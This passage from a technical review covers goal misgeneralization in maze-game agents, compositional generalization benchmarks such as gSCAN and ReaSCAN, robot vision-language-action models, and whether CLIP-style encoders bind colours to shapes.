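An agent that uses the green channel would appear to choose by shape in one test and by colour in the other, although it follows the same rule in both. Under this explanation, shape must still have some influence, because when two objects are equally bright in that channel, the agent has no other reason to choose the line.

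The original game has textured backgrounds whose colours aren't evenly spread across the channels, which could explain why the red and green lines gave such different results. The researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two colours were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a green line and a red line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

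If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to detect the line's shape while also having a weaker preference for green.

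Another result is harder to reconcile with the colour-channel explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Because the line appears in only one channel, they expected no goal misgeneralization. Given a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the gem. Some agents in this group also seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls. The paper doesn't explain the split, but a similar aversion to the green in a yellow line might. The colour channel probably explains much of the agents' behaviour, but not all of it.

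### The same training with a different seed

These agents illustrate *underspecification*, in which the training data don't determine which of several rules a network learns. In the test with the green line, agents whose training differed only in the seed made opposite choices. Testing one agent in thousands of mazes would precisely measure that agent's preference but wouldn't reveal this variation between agents.

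Some seeds produced very unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in pure red, green or blue. The researchers searched thousands of measurements for oddities, so finding some isn't surprising, but they used 1,000 mazes per pair, which makes the extreme preferences hard to dismiss as noise.

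If one agent in 500 behaves in some unusual way, a developer who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of producing none that do. A developer who trains only one agent will almost certainly miss the behaviour, and if it does appear, will have no way of knowing that it is unusual.

### More shapes, more colours and a training history

A larger maze study found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object and 96 to reach one kind and then a second. The training objects were crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings, in black, red or blue. They tested all 108 agents on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

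The agents' preferences depended heavily on the particular shape and colour they were trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour or shape used in training.

Brown and Young fitted a model that describes these preferences with a table of similarity scores between features. In a simplified form, for an agent that starts with no preferences, the value of a new object after training is proportional to

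φ′ · SSᵀφ,

where φ lists the features of the training goal, φ′ lists those of the new object, and SSᵀ is the table of scores. In practice, this means adding four scores, because each of the new object's two features pairs with each of the goal's two. Using the published table:

- After training on a red cross, a blue cross scores 7.87 and a red ring scores 3.10. The cross-with-cross score is 8.88 and the red-with-red score is only 4.52.
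- After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond scores 3.63 and a red ring scores 4.14. The diamond-with-diamond score is only 3.50.

The model therefore predicts that agents will choose by shape in one case and by colour in the other, even though the training method and the red are the same. These scores were fitted to the agents' choices, so they summarise the pattern but don't independently confirm it. In a stronger test, a version fitted only to agents with one training goal also predicted the choices of agents with two, with about half the error of a model that treats every outcome as equally likely.

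Agents trained first to reach a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than agents trained only on the red cross. This is probably because going to red things already earned most of the reward in the second stage, so the agents had little pressure to learn about crosses. A robot that has learned to fetch many other red objects before it meets a red key might likewise learn little about the key's shape.

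Brown and Young attribute the greater influence of shape to their agents' convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. This can't be a general explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network and their agent mostly chose by colour. The two studies differ in their objects, image sizes and network designs, and no experiment has shown which difference matters. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, and the random seed can change an agent's choices considerably, so their averages across many agents are more reliable than the result for any single sequence.

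### When the goal is a word

The maze agents received no instructions. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* applied the same design to word meaning. It adapted a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, which found that young children tend to assume a new word refers to an object's shape.

In each episode, the agent received one word and earned a reward for bumping into whichever of two objects matched it. The training vocabulary included ordinary colour and shape words, along with nonsense words such as "dax". The target for "dax" was always a black pencil, and the agent never saw black or a pencil otherwise. In the test, the agent received "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Blue and forks were absent from training, so neither object was more familiar than the other.

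The researchers scored each choice by shape as +10 and each choice by colour as −10, then averaged over 1,000 test episodes. They compared three training vocabularies:

| Colour words | Shape words | How the agent treated "dax" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | strongly as a colour word |
| 8 | 8 | as a colour word |
| 0 | 20 | as a shape word |

The agent had the same kind of experience with "dax" in all three cases, so the other words it learned influenced what it took "dax" to mean. The last vocabulary had more shape words and no colour words, so the comparison doesn't show exactly what was needed to produce a preference for shape. The researchers generally reported the best five of 16 training runs, so the results don't show how much agents vary between runs.

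The researchers suggest that the balanced vocabulary still led to a preference for colour because the pixel values give the agent colour directly, while it has to compute shape from many pixels. They found some evidence for this in a modified agent that could draw on different layers of its vision network. It used the early layers more for colour words and the later ones more for shape words. The researchers suggest that training data could also explain why *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* found a preference for shape in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many more ImageNet categories depend on shape than on colour.

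The vision-language models that VLAs are built on have a far larger and less controlled training history. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models (versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o) by giving them a few examples in a prompt, without further training. A prompt might label a green cube "dax" and a yellow sphere "fep", then ask for the label of a yellow cube. On average, the models chose by shape somewhat more often than by colour.

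In tasks with nonsense labels, all three models relied on shape more when the examples were pictures than when they were written descriptions. Models also relied on shape more when a description mentioned it before colour, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when colour came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first property mentioned as more important, as people sometimes do. The size and even the direction of these effects varied between models and tasks. All three models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

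### What a choice cannot settle

A forced choice can't show whether an agent requires both cues. If "dax" means a black pencil, neither a blue pencil nor a black fork is a dax, but an agent that has learned this must still bump into one of them or run out of time. One of Allen and colleagues' tasks allowed models to refuse. They gave a model three examples with the same colour, shape and nonsense label, then tested whether it would extend the label to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour. When the examples were descriptions, Claude and GPT-4o refused to extend it to either object. A model that requires both cues would do this, but so would one that is simply cautious about unfamiliar labels.

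The choice also can't show that the agent made a mistake. Someone who has only ever called black pencils "dax" hasn't said what to call a black fork. The yellow gem and the red line raise the same problem, so a tester who wants to apply Definition 2.1 has to decide which of them deserves the reward. The coin experiment is different because the coin is still present and the researchers' reward function still applies to it. When the coin is placed at random, an agent that runs past it fails by the researchers' standard, even though nothing in its training contradicted going to the right.

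The original test shows which cue has more influence on an agent's choice when no object matches in both colour and shape. When a user asks for "the red key", however, a red key is usually present. An agent that chooses the black fork as a "dax" might still choose correctly between a black fork and a black pencil, because the pencil matches in both colour and shape. Testing whether it would go to the wrong object requires a scene in which one object fits the whole instruction, as in tests on held-out combinations.

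Conflicting cues can also have a right answer when one of them is the user's instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested this with two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, in the LIBERO benchmark. For one version of each policy, the researchers painted a square on every training image whose colour indicated the task, and later made the square conflict with the instruction. In some tasks, the instruction added nothing to what the scene already showed. One training recipe led the policy to ignore this redundant instruction entirely. The other led the policy to keep using it, and as a result the policy failed two fifths of its episodes when the instruction and the square conflicted.

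## Tests on combinations of words and attributes left out of training

When an agent must choose between a blue pencil and a black fork for "dax", neither choice is clearly wrong. A test on a held-out combination has one right answer. When the tester asks for "the red square", the agent knows both words and has seen both attributes, but never together. The room contains only one red square, so anyone who understands the two words can find it.

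The other objects in the room matter as much as the pairing being tested. If they are all blue and round, an agent that has learned only "red" or only "square" will succeed. If the red square is the only new kind of object in view, an agent could also succeed by picking whatever looks unfamiliar. Since 2017, researchers have gradually changed the tests to rule out these shortcuts.

### Colour and shape in a simulated room

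Hermann and colleagues tested their 3D agent on two-word descriptions such as "blue ladder". The vocabulary's 40 shape words and 13 colour words make 520 possible pairs. The agent trained on about 90% of them and saw the rest only in the test. (The paper's lists of held-out words, five shapes and four colours, don't quite fit this figure. They cover 4% of the pairs if a held-out pair must contain both a listed shape and a listed colour, and 39% if it needs only one.) Both objects in a test room came from the held-out pairs, so the agent couldn't find the target by ruling out a familiar object.

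The agent learned to follow the new descriptions, even in a version of the experiment where it never received a colour word or a shape word on its own and had to work out what a word like "blue" means from whole phrases. This version took fewer training episodes, which the researchers attributed to the extra information in a two-word instruction. The published curves average the best five of 16 training settings, so they are better evidence of what this kind of agent can learn under good conditions than of how a typical training run goes.

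The two objects could also differ in both colour and shape, in which case either word alone identified the target. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) prevented this by making the other object share either the target's colour or its shape. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, an agent that follows only the colour word is always right when the shapes match and right half the time when the colours match, or 75% overall. Their agents reached 97% on held-out pairs in a 3D room and 91% in a 2D grid, so they must have used both words in most trials.

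### What helped these agents generalise

The 2D and 3D scores come from five agents each, and the six-point difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The gap was clearer when Hill and colleagues left some pairings of a verb and an object out of training. Agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there. They succeeded in 63% of trials in the 3D room and 40% in the grid.

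The agent's viewpoint seems to explain most of this gap. The grid agent normally saw the whole 9-by-9 grid from above. When the researchers gave it a 5-by-5 window centred on itself, training became harder, but the test score rose from 40% to 60%. They think this is probably because the agent now always occupied the same place in its view. Control experiments indicated that seeing less of the grid was not enough by itself to improve the score.

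Moving around also helped with held-out pairs. Hill and colleagues trained nearly the same network on the colour and shape task both as an agent that walks up to an object and as a classifier that answers "left" or "right" from the first image alone. On held-out pairs the agent scored 100%. The classifier scored 95% on familiar pairs but 80% on held-out ones, not far above the 75% it could have scored using colour alone. The agent sees each object from many distances and angles as it walks, which Hill and colleagues describe as an implicit form of data augmentation.

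One experiment varied the number of training objects using instructions with "not". For example, an agent had to find something that was not a box in a room with a box and one other object. After learning "not" with 6 objects, the agent followed such instructions for new objects only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. With 40 training objects it succeeded 60% of the time, and with 100 it succeeded 78% of the time. These figures are only for negation, so they don't show how many colours or shapes an agent needs before it can combine them.

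Another grid task compared agents with and without language. Each agent had to collect objects of one kind, such as red squares, and avoid another kind that differed in colour or shape. Some agents received the name of the right kind. Others had to guess, and the researchers counted only the episodes in which the first guess was right. Both groups did well above chance on colour and shape pairs that they had not met in training, and with enough training the difference between them nearly vanished. But the agents without language only had to find more objects like the one they had just collected. They never had to link a word to a colour, which is the step that fails when an agent misgrounds an instruction.

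### A grid where every attribute is given

Ruis and colleagues built the gSCAN (grounded SCAN) benchmark to test several kinds of new combination with one training set. The agent stands in a 6-by-6 grid and receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" or "push the square cautiously". Objects come in four colours, three shapes and four sizes. The agent learns from 367,933 demonstrations and answers each command with a sequence of symbols for walking, turning, pushing, pulling and staying still.

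The agent receives 16 numbers for each cell instead of a picture: four for the colour of the object there, three for its shape, four for its size, and five for the agent's own position and heading. For a red square of size 2, the numbers for "red", "square" and "size 2" are 1, and the other attribute numbers are 0.

The score is the percentage of *exact matches*, answers in which the whole sequence of actions is correct. An agent that walks to the wrong object and one that misses the last turn on the way to the right object both score zero.

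Ruis and colleagues left colour and shape pairs out of training in two ways:

- Yellow squares were the target 16,725 times in training, but the command always called them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". The agent had walked to yellow squares without ever hearing the phrase "yellow square".
- Red squares were never the target in training, although they often stood in the background. The agent had neither heard "red square" nor learned to go to one.

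A third test concerned relative size. In training, the agent had often gone to circles of size 2 when the command called them "the green circle" or "the big circle". In the test, a circle of that size was the smaller one, and the command called it "small".

The table gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs. GECA is a method of adding training examples.

| Test | What is new | Exact matches, basic network | Exact matches, with GECA |
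|---|---|---|---|
| Random | only the layout | 97.69% ± 0.22 | 87.6% ± 1.19 |
| Yellow squares | the phrase "yellow square" | 54.96% ± 39.39 | 34.92% ± 39.30 |
| Red squares | a red square as the target | 23.51% ± 21.82 | 78.77% ± 6.63 |
| Relative size | "small" for a circle of size 2 | 35.02% ± 2.35 | 33.19% ± 3.69 |

The average for yellow squares is a poor summary of the three runs. Their standard deviation was 39 points, so at least one run must have been more than 30 points from the average. Training on the same data seems to have produced networks that respond to the new phrase very differently, just as maze agents trained with different seeds preferred different objects.

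The relative-size result is steadier. When the command also named the colour, the basic network scored 53%. These scenes always contained two circles of the named colour in different sizes, so an agent that understood the colour and shape but guessed the size would score about the same.

The basic network scored 8.48% on the exact words "the red square", below the 16.67% that an agent would have scored by picking an object at random and walking to it correctly. One possible reason is that red squares often appeared in the background during training but were never the right answer. A network could therefore learn to avoid them without doing any worse in training, and would still avoid them when the user asked for one.

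### Wrong object or wrong route

The network's input is a grid rather than an image, and it correctly lists the colour, shape and size of the object in every cell, so blur, bad lighting and other low-level vision problems can't explain any of these errors. The network could still mismatch colours and shapes, because it passes the grid through filters up to seven cells wide, which mix information from neighbouring objects.

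Ruis and colleagues looked at attention, the weight the network puts on each cell as it chooses its actions, to find out whether the agent had chosen the wrong object or only the wrong movements. In the random test, the target had the most weight in 94% of episodes. Among episodes that ended in an error, the target had the most weight in 0.08% for yellow squares, 47% for red squares and 4% for relative size. The 94% covers all episodes, not just failures, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other figures, but the contrast for yellow squares is too large for this to matter.

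Ruis and colleagues interpret the results for both colours as clear failures to identify the target. This interpretation fits the yellow squares very well but only about half of the errors on red squares. In the other half, the network attended most to the right object and still produced a wrong sequence.

The test with targets to the south-west, the direction missing from training, gave the opposite result. The agent attended to the correct cell but had no exact matches. It ended up in the correct row or column 63.10% of the time. To reach such a target, it had to turn left three times or right twice at separate points in the sequence, and it never produced either pattern.

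An agent that fails the south-west test has apparently understood which object the user wants, whereas one that fails on yellow squares apparently hasn't. The exact-match score doesn't reflect this difference, and it makes the south-west failure look much worse, at 0% compared with 55% for yellow squares.

The agent's final position is a more direct check than attention. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used this check on three tests that their own, stronger network failed. Two involved unfamiliar uses of adverbs, such as pulling an object "while spinning". On these, the network got 0% and 22.16% of the action sequences exactly right but stopped at the right position in 97.91% and 88.16% of cases. In the third, where the target was to the south-west, it never stopped at the right position, though it reached the right row or column in nearly 80% of cases.

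### Putting the missing pairs into the data

GECA, short for good-enough compositional data augmentation, changes the training data and leaves the network unchanged. It finds fragments that occur in similar surroundings, treats them as interchangeable, and swaps them to create new examples. For gSCAN, it could turn a demonstration of walking to a red circle into one of walking to a red square by replacing the circle in the grid with a square and keeping the actions.

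Augmenting the training data with GECA raised the score on red squares from 23.51% to 78.77%, but training then included red squares as targets. Ruis and colleagues report that GECA added 83,887 such examples. GECA had therefore done the recombination in the data before the network was trained on it.

The network still had to combine "red" with "square" itself, because the command did not call the square red in any of the 83,887 examples. After augmentation, red squares were familiar as targets but never named by colour, as yellow squares had been all along. The network now scored 97.95% on commands containing "the red square", but it averaged only 34.92% on yellow squares, with enormous variation between runs. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since the augmented set contained only 10,936 examples with a yellow square as the target, but nobody tested this directly.

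GECA also lowered the score on the random test by ten points. Its assumption of interchangeability fails for gSCAN's verbs and adverbs. GECA removed every command that used "red" to describe a red circle.

### Nearly solved, then harder again

A year later, Qiu and colleagues solved most of gSCAN with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Using the original training data, it scored 99.90% on yellow squares, 99.25% on red squares and 99.02% on relative size. Its key feature was *cross-modal attention* in both directions, which let the representation of each word draw on the grid and the representation of each cell draw on the words. Without this feature, the score on the random test, which used familiar combinations, was still 96.69%, but yellow squares fell to 31.42% and red squares to 32.39%. The two networks had learned quite different things from the same demonstrations,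 despite performing almost equally well on familiar combinations.

The test was also easier than it looked. In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) counted how often an agent needs both words to find the target. For yellow squares, it needed both in 62.7% of cases, while colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. An agent that follows only colour, and guesses between two yellow objects when colour isn't enough, would score about 63%. The 54.96% in the first gSCAN results therefore doesn't show that the basic network ever combined the two words. Qiu and colleagues' 99.90% is far too high for colour alone to explain.

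Wu and colleagues built a harder benchmark, ReaSCAN, in which the test for "yellow square" always includes squares of other colours and yellow objects of other shapes. Commands can also describe an object by its relation to others, as in "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". The table compares the scores of similar networks on the two benchmarks.

| Network | gSCAN, yellow squares | gSCAN, red squares | ReaSCAN, yellow squares | ReaSCAN, red squares |
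|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network from gSCAN (adapted for ReaSCAN) | 54.96% | 23.51% | 50.36% | 14.65% |
| Network that treats the scene as a graph of objects | 99.08% | 80.31% | 92.25% | 42.05% |
| Transformer of Qiu and colleagues | 99.90% | 99.25% | 96.7% | 58.9% |

Red squares are the harder case in every row. In ReaSCAN's training data they appear in the background 266,164 times and are never the target, so a network can again learn that a red square is the wrong answer.

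The choice of other objects in the scene greatly affects scores, even when no pair was left out of training. On commands with two relations, the basic network scored 52.77% with carefully chosen competitors and 89.81% with random ones. A high score on this kind of test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else was in the scene.

In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) raised the ReaSCAN score on red squares to 93.1% with a modified transformer. One of their changes fixed a flaw in the input. A large box in ReaSCAN can have another object in its corner, and the input described that cell by adding the box's numbers to the object's. The sum shows which colours and shapes are present but not which colour belongs to which shape. Symbolic input therefore does not always solve the binding problem in advance, and in this case no network could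 have recovered the pairing from that cell.

They also separated the choice of target from the movement more convincingly than attention could. When they added the number of the target's cell to the end of each command, in both training and testing, accuracy rose to 99.9% in every ReaSCAN test. The network's errors on ReaSCAN therefore came from finding the target rather than moving to it. ReaSCAN doesn't test new directions, however, and their network still failed gSCAN's south-west and adverb tests. By 2022, at least among networks that receive symbolic attributes, target errors had become rare on gSCAN, but movement errors remained.

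### How a network can combine two words

Sikarwar and colleagues then reduced the task until they could follow the whole calculation. Their smallest network has one layer and only has to point to the right cell. When it receives "red cylinder", it gives each cell i a score of roughly

Lᵢ ≈ 2 + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where j runs over the words of the command, αᵢⱼ is the attention that cell i gives to word j, and sⱼ is the contribution of that word. The product αᵢⱼ sⱼ is large if the word matches an attribute of the object in the cell, and small if it doesn't. The network chooses the cell with the highest score:

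| Object in the cell | Match with "red" | Match with "cylinder" | Large terms in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | yes | yes | 2 |
| Red circle | yes | no | 1 |
| Blue cylinder | no | yes | 1 |
| Green square | no | no | 0 |

Each word adds its own term, so the calculation works for a pair missing from training, provided the network has learned each word from other pairs. The network scored 100% on red circles, which never appeared in training. It also scored 100% on green squares, which appeared in training but were never the target, though only after the researchers changed the mix of training examples. This again suggests that a pair the network has learned to reject can be harder than one that was absent from training.

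The same formula may help explain the choice tests. If the room contains no red cylinder, the red circle and the blue cylinder each have one large term, and the agent goes to the one whose term is larger.

### Composition or coverage

A high score on a held-out pair could mean that the agent composes the meanings of the two words, or that the training data include so many similar pairs that it has very little left to infer. gSCAN has only 12 pairs of colour and shape, and an agent that has never gone to a red square has gone to red circles, red cylinders and squares of three other colours many thousands of times. Hill and colleagues concede that one can always describe their own agents' success as interpolation.

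Coverage clearly matters, since the transformer of Qiu and colleagues began to fail on most gSCAN tests when trained on less than about 40% of the data. Even that 40% is around 145,000 demonstrations for a very small vocabulary, and a person who knew the words would need none. Ruis and colleagues cite a similar problem in BabyAI, a grid world from 2019 in which agents needed large numbers of demonstrations and generalised poorly on compositional tasks.

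Variety can matter more than quantity. Eisermann, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation*, trained a network to watch a simulated robot arm and describe what it did in phrases such as "push left yellow banana". Training always consisted of 5,000 interactions. It included pushing the yellow banana to the right, for example, but never to the left. The researchers changed only the variety of the objects and actions:

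- With four objects, each in its own colour, the network described none of the held-out interactions correctly, although it scored about 95% on familiar ones.
- With nine objects in one colour each and two actions, it scored 18% if no other object shared the held-out object's colour, and 37% if one did.
- When every object could appear in six colours, it scored between 63% and 67%.

In the first case, nothing in training required the network to separate "yellow" from "banana", because the two words always appeared together. The red-key room has the same defect. The scores above are for scenes with one object. When a second object was in view, the network had to identify which one the arm was moving, and it got at most about 16% of held-out interactions right. Eisermann and colleagues relate this to the binding problem, but accuracy on familiar interactions also fell steeply, so part of the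 difficulty was not specific to new combinations. Because their network describes actions and doesn't follow instructions, the results are evidence about learning combinations and only indirectly about choosing a target.

But coverage alone can't explain all the successes. The transformer was trained on the same data with and without cross-modal attention, and only one version could handle the new pairs. In the smallest network of Sikarwar and colleagues, each word's separate contribution is visible. The most reasonable reading is that these networks compose colour and shape, and that they learn to do so only if the training data make separate word meanings more useful than memorised pairs. How much variety this takes depends on the network, and no one has a formula for it.

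Some failures on held-out combinations are also the tester's fault. In one ReaSCAN test, a typical command asks for a red square "that is" in the same row as a blue cylinder "that is" in the same column as a green circle. The second relation describes the cylinder, but in training a second relation always followed "and" and described the first object. Sikarwar and colleagues' network scored only 27.3% on this test, and in 93% of cases it gave the answer that would have been right if the command had said "and". This reading was consistent with everything in its training. When they included such commands in training and tested on longer ones, the score was 85.6%. An agent can only be expected to find the one answer that is right to an English speaker if its training has ruled out the alternatives.

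### New pairings for robots that already know the words

A pairing left out of the robot data may still appear in a vision-language-action model's web pretraining data. Success on that pairing is therefore weaker evidence of composition than success in gSCAN, and failure is more surprising.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tests SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, on new pairings of object and place. During training, each object appeared in three regions. The test put it in two others, where only different objects had appeared before. Success fell from 44% on familiar pairings to 0% on new ones. The arm always reached the right object in familiar pairings but did not do so reliably in new ones. Its ability to grasp any object, right or wrong, declined much less. In gSCAN's terms, this is mainly a target error, and it resembles the position rule more than a confusion of colour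 and shape.

In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a split between target and movement to repair the robot's behaviour. A separate module finds the instructed object. The system then guides the gripper to a nearby position similar to those in the demonstrations, and the original policy takes over without retraining. On new combinations of familiar elements, this raised success by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot. These are the largest gains, and the average could be much lower. The experiment is much like adding the target's cell number to a ReaSCAN command, because in both cases the network could carry out the movement once something else had located the target.

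Other researchers try to improve the policy itself. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that many methods add reworded instructions, altered scenes or examples of what the robot should have done under a different command. Most of these methods widen what training covers, as GECA does. Its own method uses only the standard demonstrations, extracts the meaning of the task separately from the current camera view, and relearns how to turn that meaning into actions.

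Some current robots don't have this problem. *APT* (2026) compares a policy of the same name with π₀.₅ on two tasks, putting items into a box and picking and placing. Both policies performed almost as well when the researchers changed the verbs and nouns in the instructions and swapped objects between the tasks. All the objects had appeared in training, and both policies succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the familiar versions. In LIBERO, however, π₀.₅ mostly went to an object's old place after Zhang, Li and colleagues moved the object. The experiments used different robots, training data and scenes, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer can't infer from either one how the model will perform on a new pairing after training on other data.

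## Whether image-text encoders keep each colour with its shape

A robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model first learns "red" and "key" from images and text on the web. Such a model usually contains part of an *image-text encoder*, a system that turns images and phrases into vectors so that a program can compare them. The most studied one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is good at detecting that a picture contains a key and something red. But when the picture shows a red key and a blue ball, CLIP often can't tell the right caption from one that swaps the colours.

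### Learning from matched captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image x into a vector f(x), and the other turns a piece of text y into a vector g(y) of the same length. The score for a pair is their cosine similarity,

s(x, y) = f(x) · g(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(y)‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The training data were 400 million images with their captions. At each step the networks receive a batch of N images and N captions, and training raises the score of each image with its own caption relative to its scores with the others. If sⱼₖ is the score of image j with caption k, the loss is

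L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ [ log( exp(t·sⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(t·sⱼₖ) ) + log( exp(t·sⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(t·sₖⱼ) ) ],

where t is a scale factor. The first logarithm is the log-probability of choosing the right caption for image j, and the second is that of choosing the right image for caption j. This is *contrastive* training. SigLIP, a later encoder, uses the same kind of score but treats every pairing of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no decision.

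Neither loss refers to colours or shapes. Suppose one image shows a red key and a blue ball, and the other captions in the batch are about dogs, pasta and bicycles. A list of what the image contains (red, blue, key, ball) is enough to find the right caption. The list fails only if the batch also contains the caption "a blue key and a red ball". An encoder that relies on lists gives both captions the same score, so it can assign the right one a probability of at most ½, and its loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If one image in 10,000 had such a swapped caption in its batch, relying on lists would add as little as 0.00007 to the average loss. A game-playing agent can go uncorrected for much the same reason when levels with a misplaced coin are rare.

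In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much image-text matching depends on anything beyond which words and visual elements are present. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photograph collections, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass horse the". Most of the models they tested were only slightly worse at finding the right image or caption. Cutting the photographs into nine patches and shuffling those also had little effect on performance. A model can therefore do well on this task without using word order or layout. The researchers hypothesize that contrastive training gives models little reason to learn either, but they didn't train a new CLIP from scratch to check this.

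### Two scenes with the same vector

A *bag of words* is a representation that keeps the words of a phrase and discards how they go together. The simplest version adds up one vector per word:

g("a red key and a blue ball") = v(a) + v(red) + v(key) + v(and) + v(a) + v(blue) + v(ball).

A text encoder that ignores word order gives "a red key and a blue ball" and "a blue key and a red ball" the same vector, because both phrases contain the same seven words. The two phrases then get the same score with every image, so improving the image network cannot separate them.

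An image vector can have the same defect. The table compares several images with the phrase "red key". Each vector has four numbers, which stand for red, blue, key and ball, so the vector for "red key" is (1, 0, 1, 0).

| Image | Vector | Score with "red key" |
|---|---|---|
| Red key and blue ball | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Blue key and red ball | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Red key alone | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
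| Red ball alone | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Blue key alone | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.50 |

In Huang and colleagues' terms, these image vectors hold the feature code but no binding information. This matters when one vector represents several objects. A robot that first cuts out each object and scores the pieces separately would still choose correctly, because each piece shows only one object.

CLIP's text network processes words in order, so it could in principle give the two phrases very different vectors. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so usefully.

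### Tests with swapped words

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to pick the right label, such as "red cube", from five, so guessing would score 20%. It scored 92.39% when the image contained one object and 31.40% when it contained two.

An encoder that stored only a list of the attributes in an image would score about as well as CLIP did with two objects. If the image shows a red cube and a yellow sphere, two of the wrong labels, "red sphere" and "yellow cube", contain only words that fit the image. The encoder could rule out the other two wrong labels, which each contain a word that doesn't fit, and guess among the remaining three labels, for a score of 33%. CLIP's mistakes also fit this account. Only the colour was wrong in 53% of them, only the shape in 45%,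 and both in less than 2%. But CLIP did worse with other targets, scoring 7.17% when they were all brown cubes or green cylinders. Guessing can't explain a score that low, so CLIP must have been biased towards some of the wrong labels.

Results on photographs vary more between models. The attribute test in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' ARO benchmark has 28,748 items. In each, a model chooses between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and the same caption with the attributes swapped. Random guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 62%, while two other models of the time, X-VLM and BLIP, scored 87% and 88%.

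The high scores may overstate how well those models bind attributes, because someone who has never seen the photograph can guess that a caption describing an open cat is wrong. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested the benchmarks then in use with two text-only models, one that scores plausibility and one that scores grammar. On nine of ten tasks, the text-only models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

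SugarCrepe, their replacement, has 7,512 items. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions, and human checkers removed any that happened to be true. The researchers then selected items so that neither plausibility nor grammar favoured the right caption. A list of the image's contents is enough to reject most of the wrong captions, which add or replace something, but not the 912 that swap two objects or two attributes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, report that CLIP scored 80% on replacements, 73% on additions and 62% on swaps, where guessing scores 50%. Plausibility doesn't favour the right caption for Lewis and colleagues' images either, because a red cube is no more plausible than a yellow one.

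*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) made it harder to succeed by luck. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions made of the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both photographs, the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

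| Score | Guessing | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 25.00% | 30.75% | 89.50% |
| Image | 25.00% | 10.50% | 88.50% |
| Group | 16.67% | 8.00% | 85.50% |

CLIP's image score on Winoground is well below chance. An encoder that nearly ignores word order would produce this result. If the two captions have almost the same vector, the photograph that fits one better will usually fit the other better too, so the model picks the same photograph for both captions and fails the item. However, Winoground measures more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

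If CLIP confuses pairings because its training batches seldom contained closely matching captions or images, adding them should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on batches with swapped captions and similar-looking images, and its score on their attribute test rose from 62% to 71%. Hsieh and colleagues found that methods of this kind looked far more effective on older benchmarks than on SugarCrepe. Some of the benefit remains, since Koishigarina and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The lack of close matches in training is probably part of the explanation, but these experiments don't show that it is all of it.

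### Information that is present but not aligned

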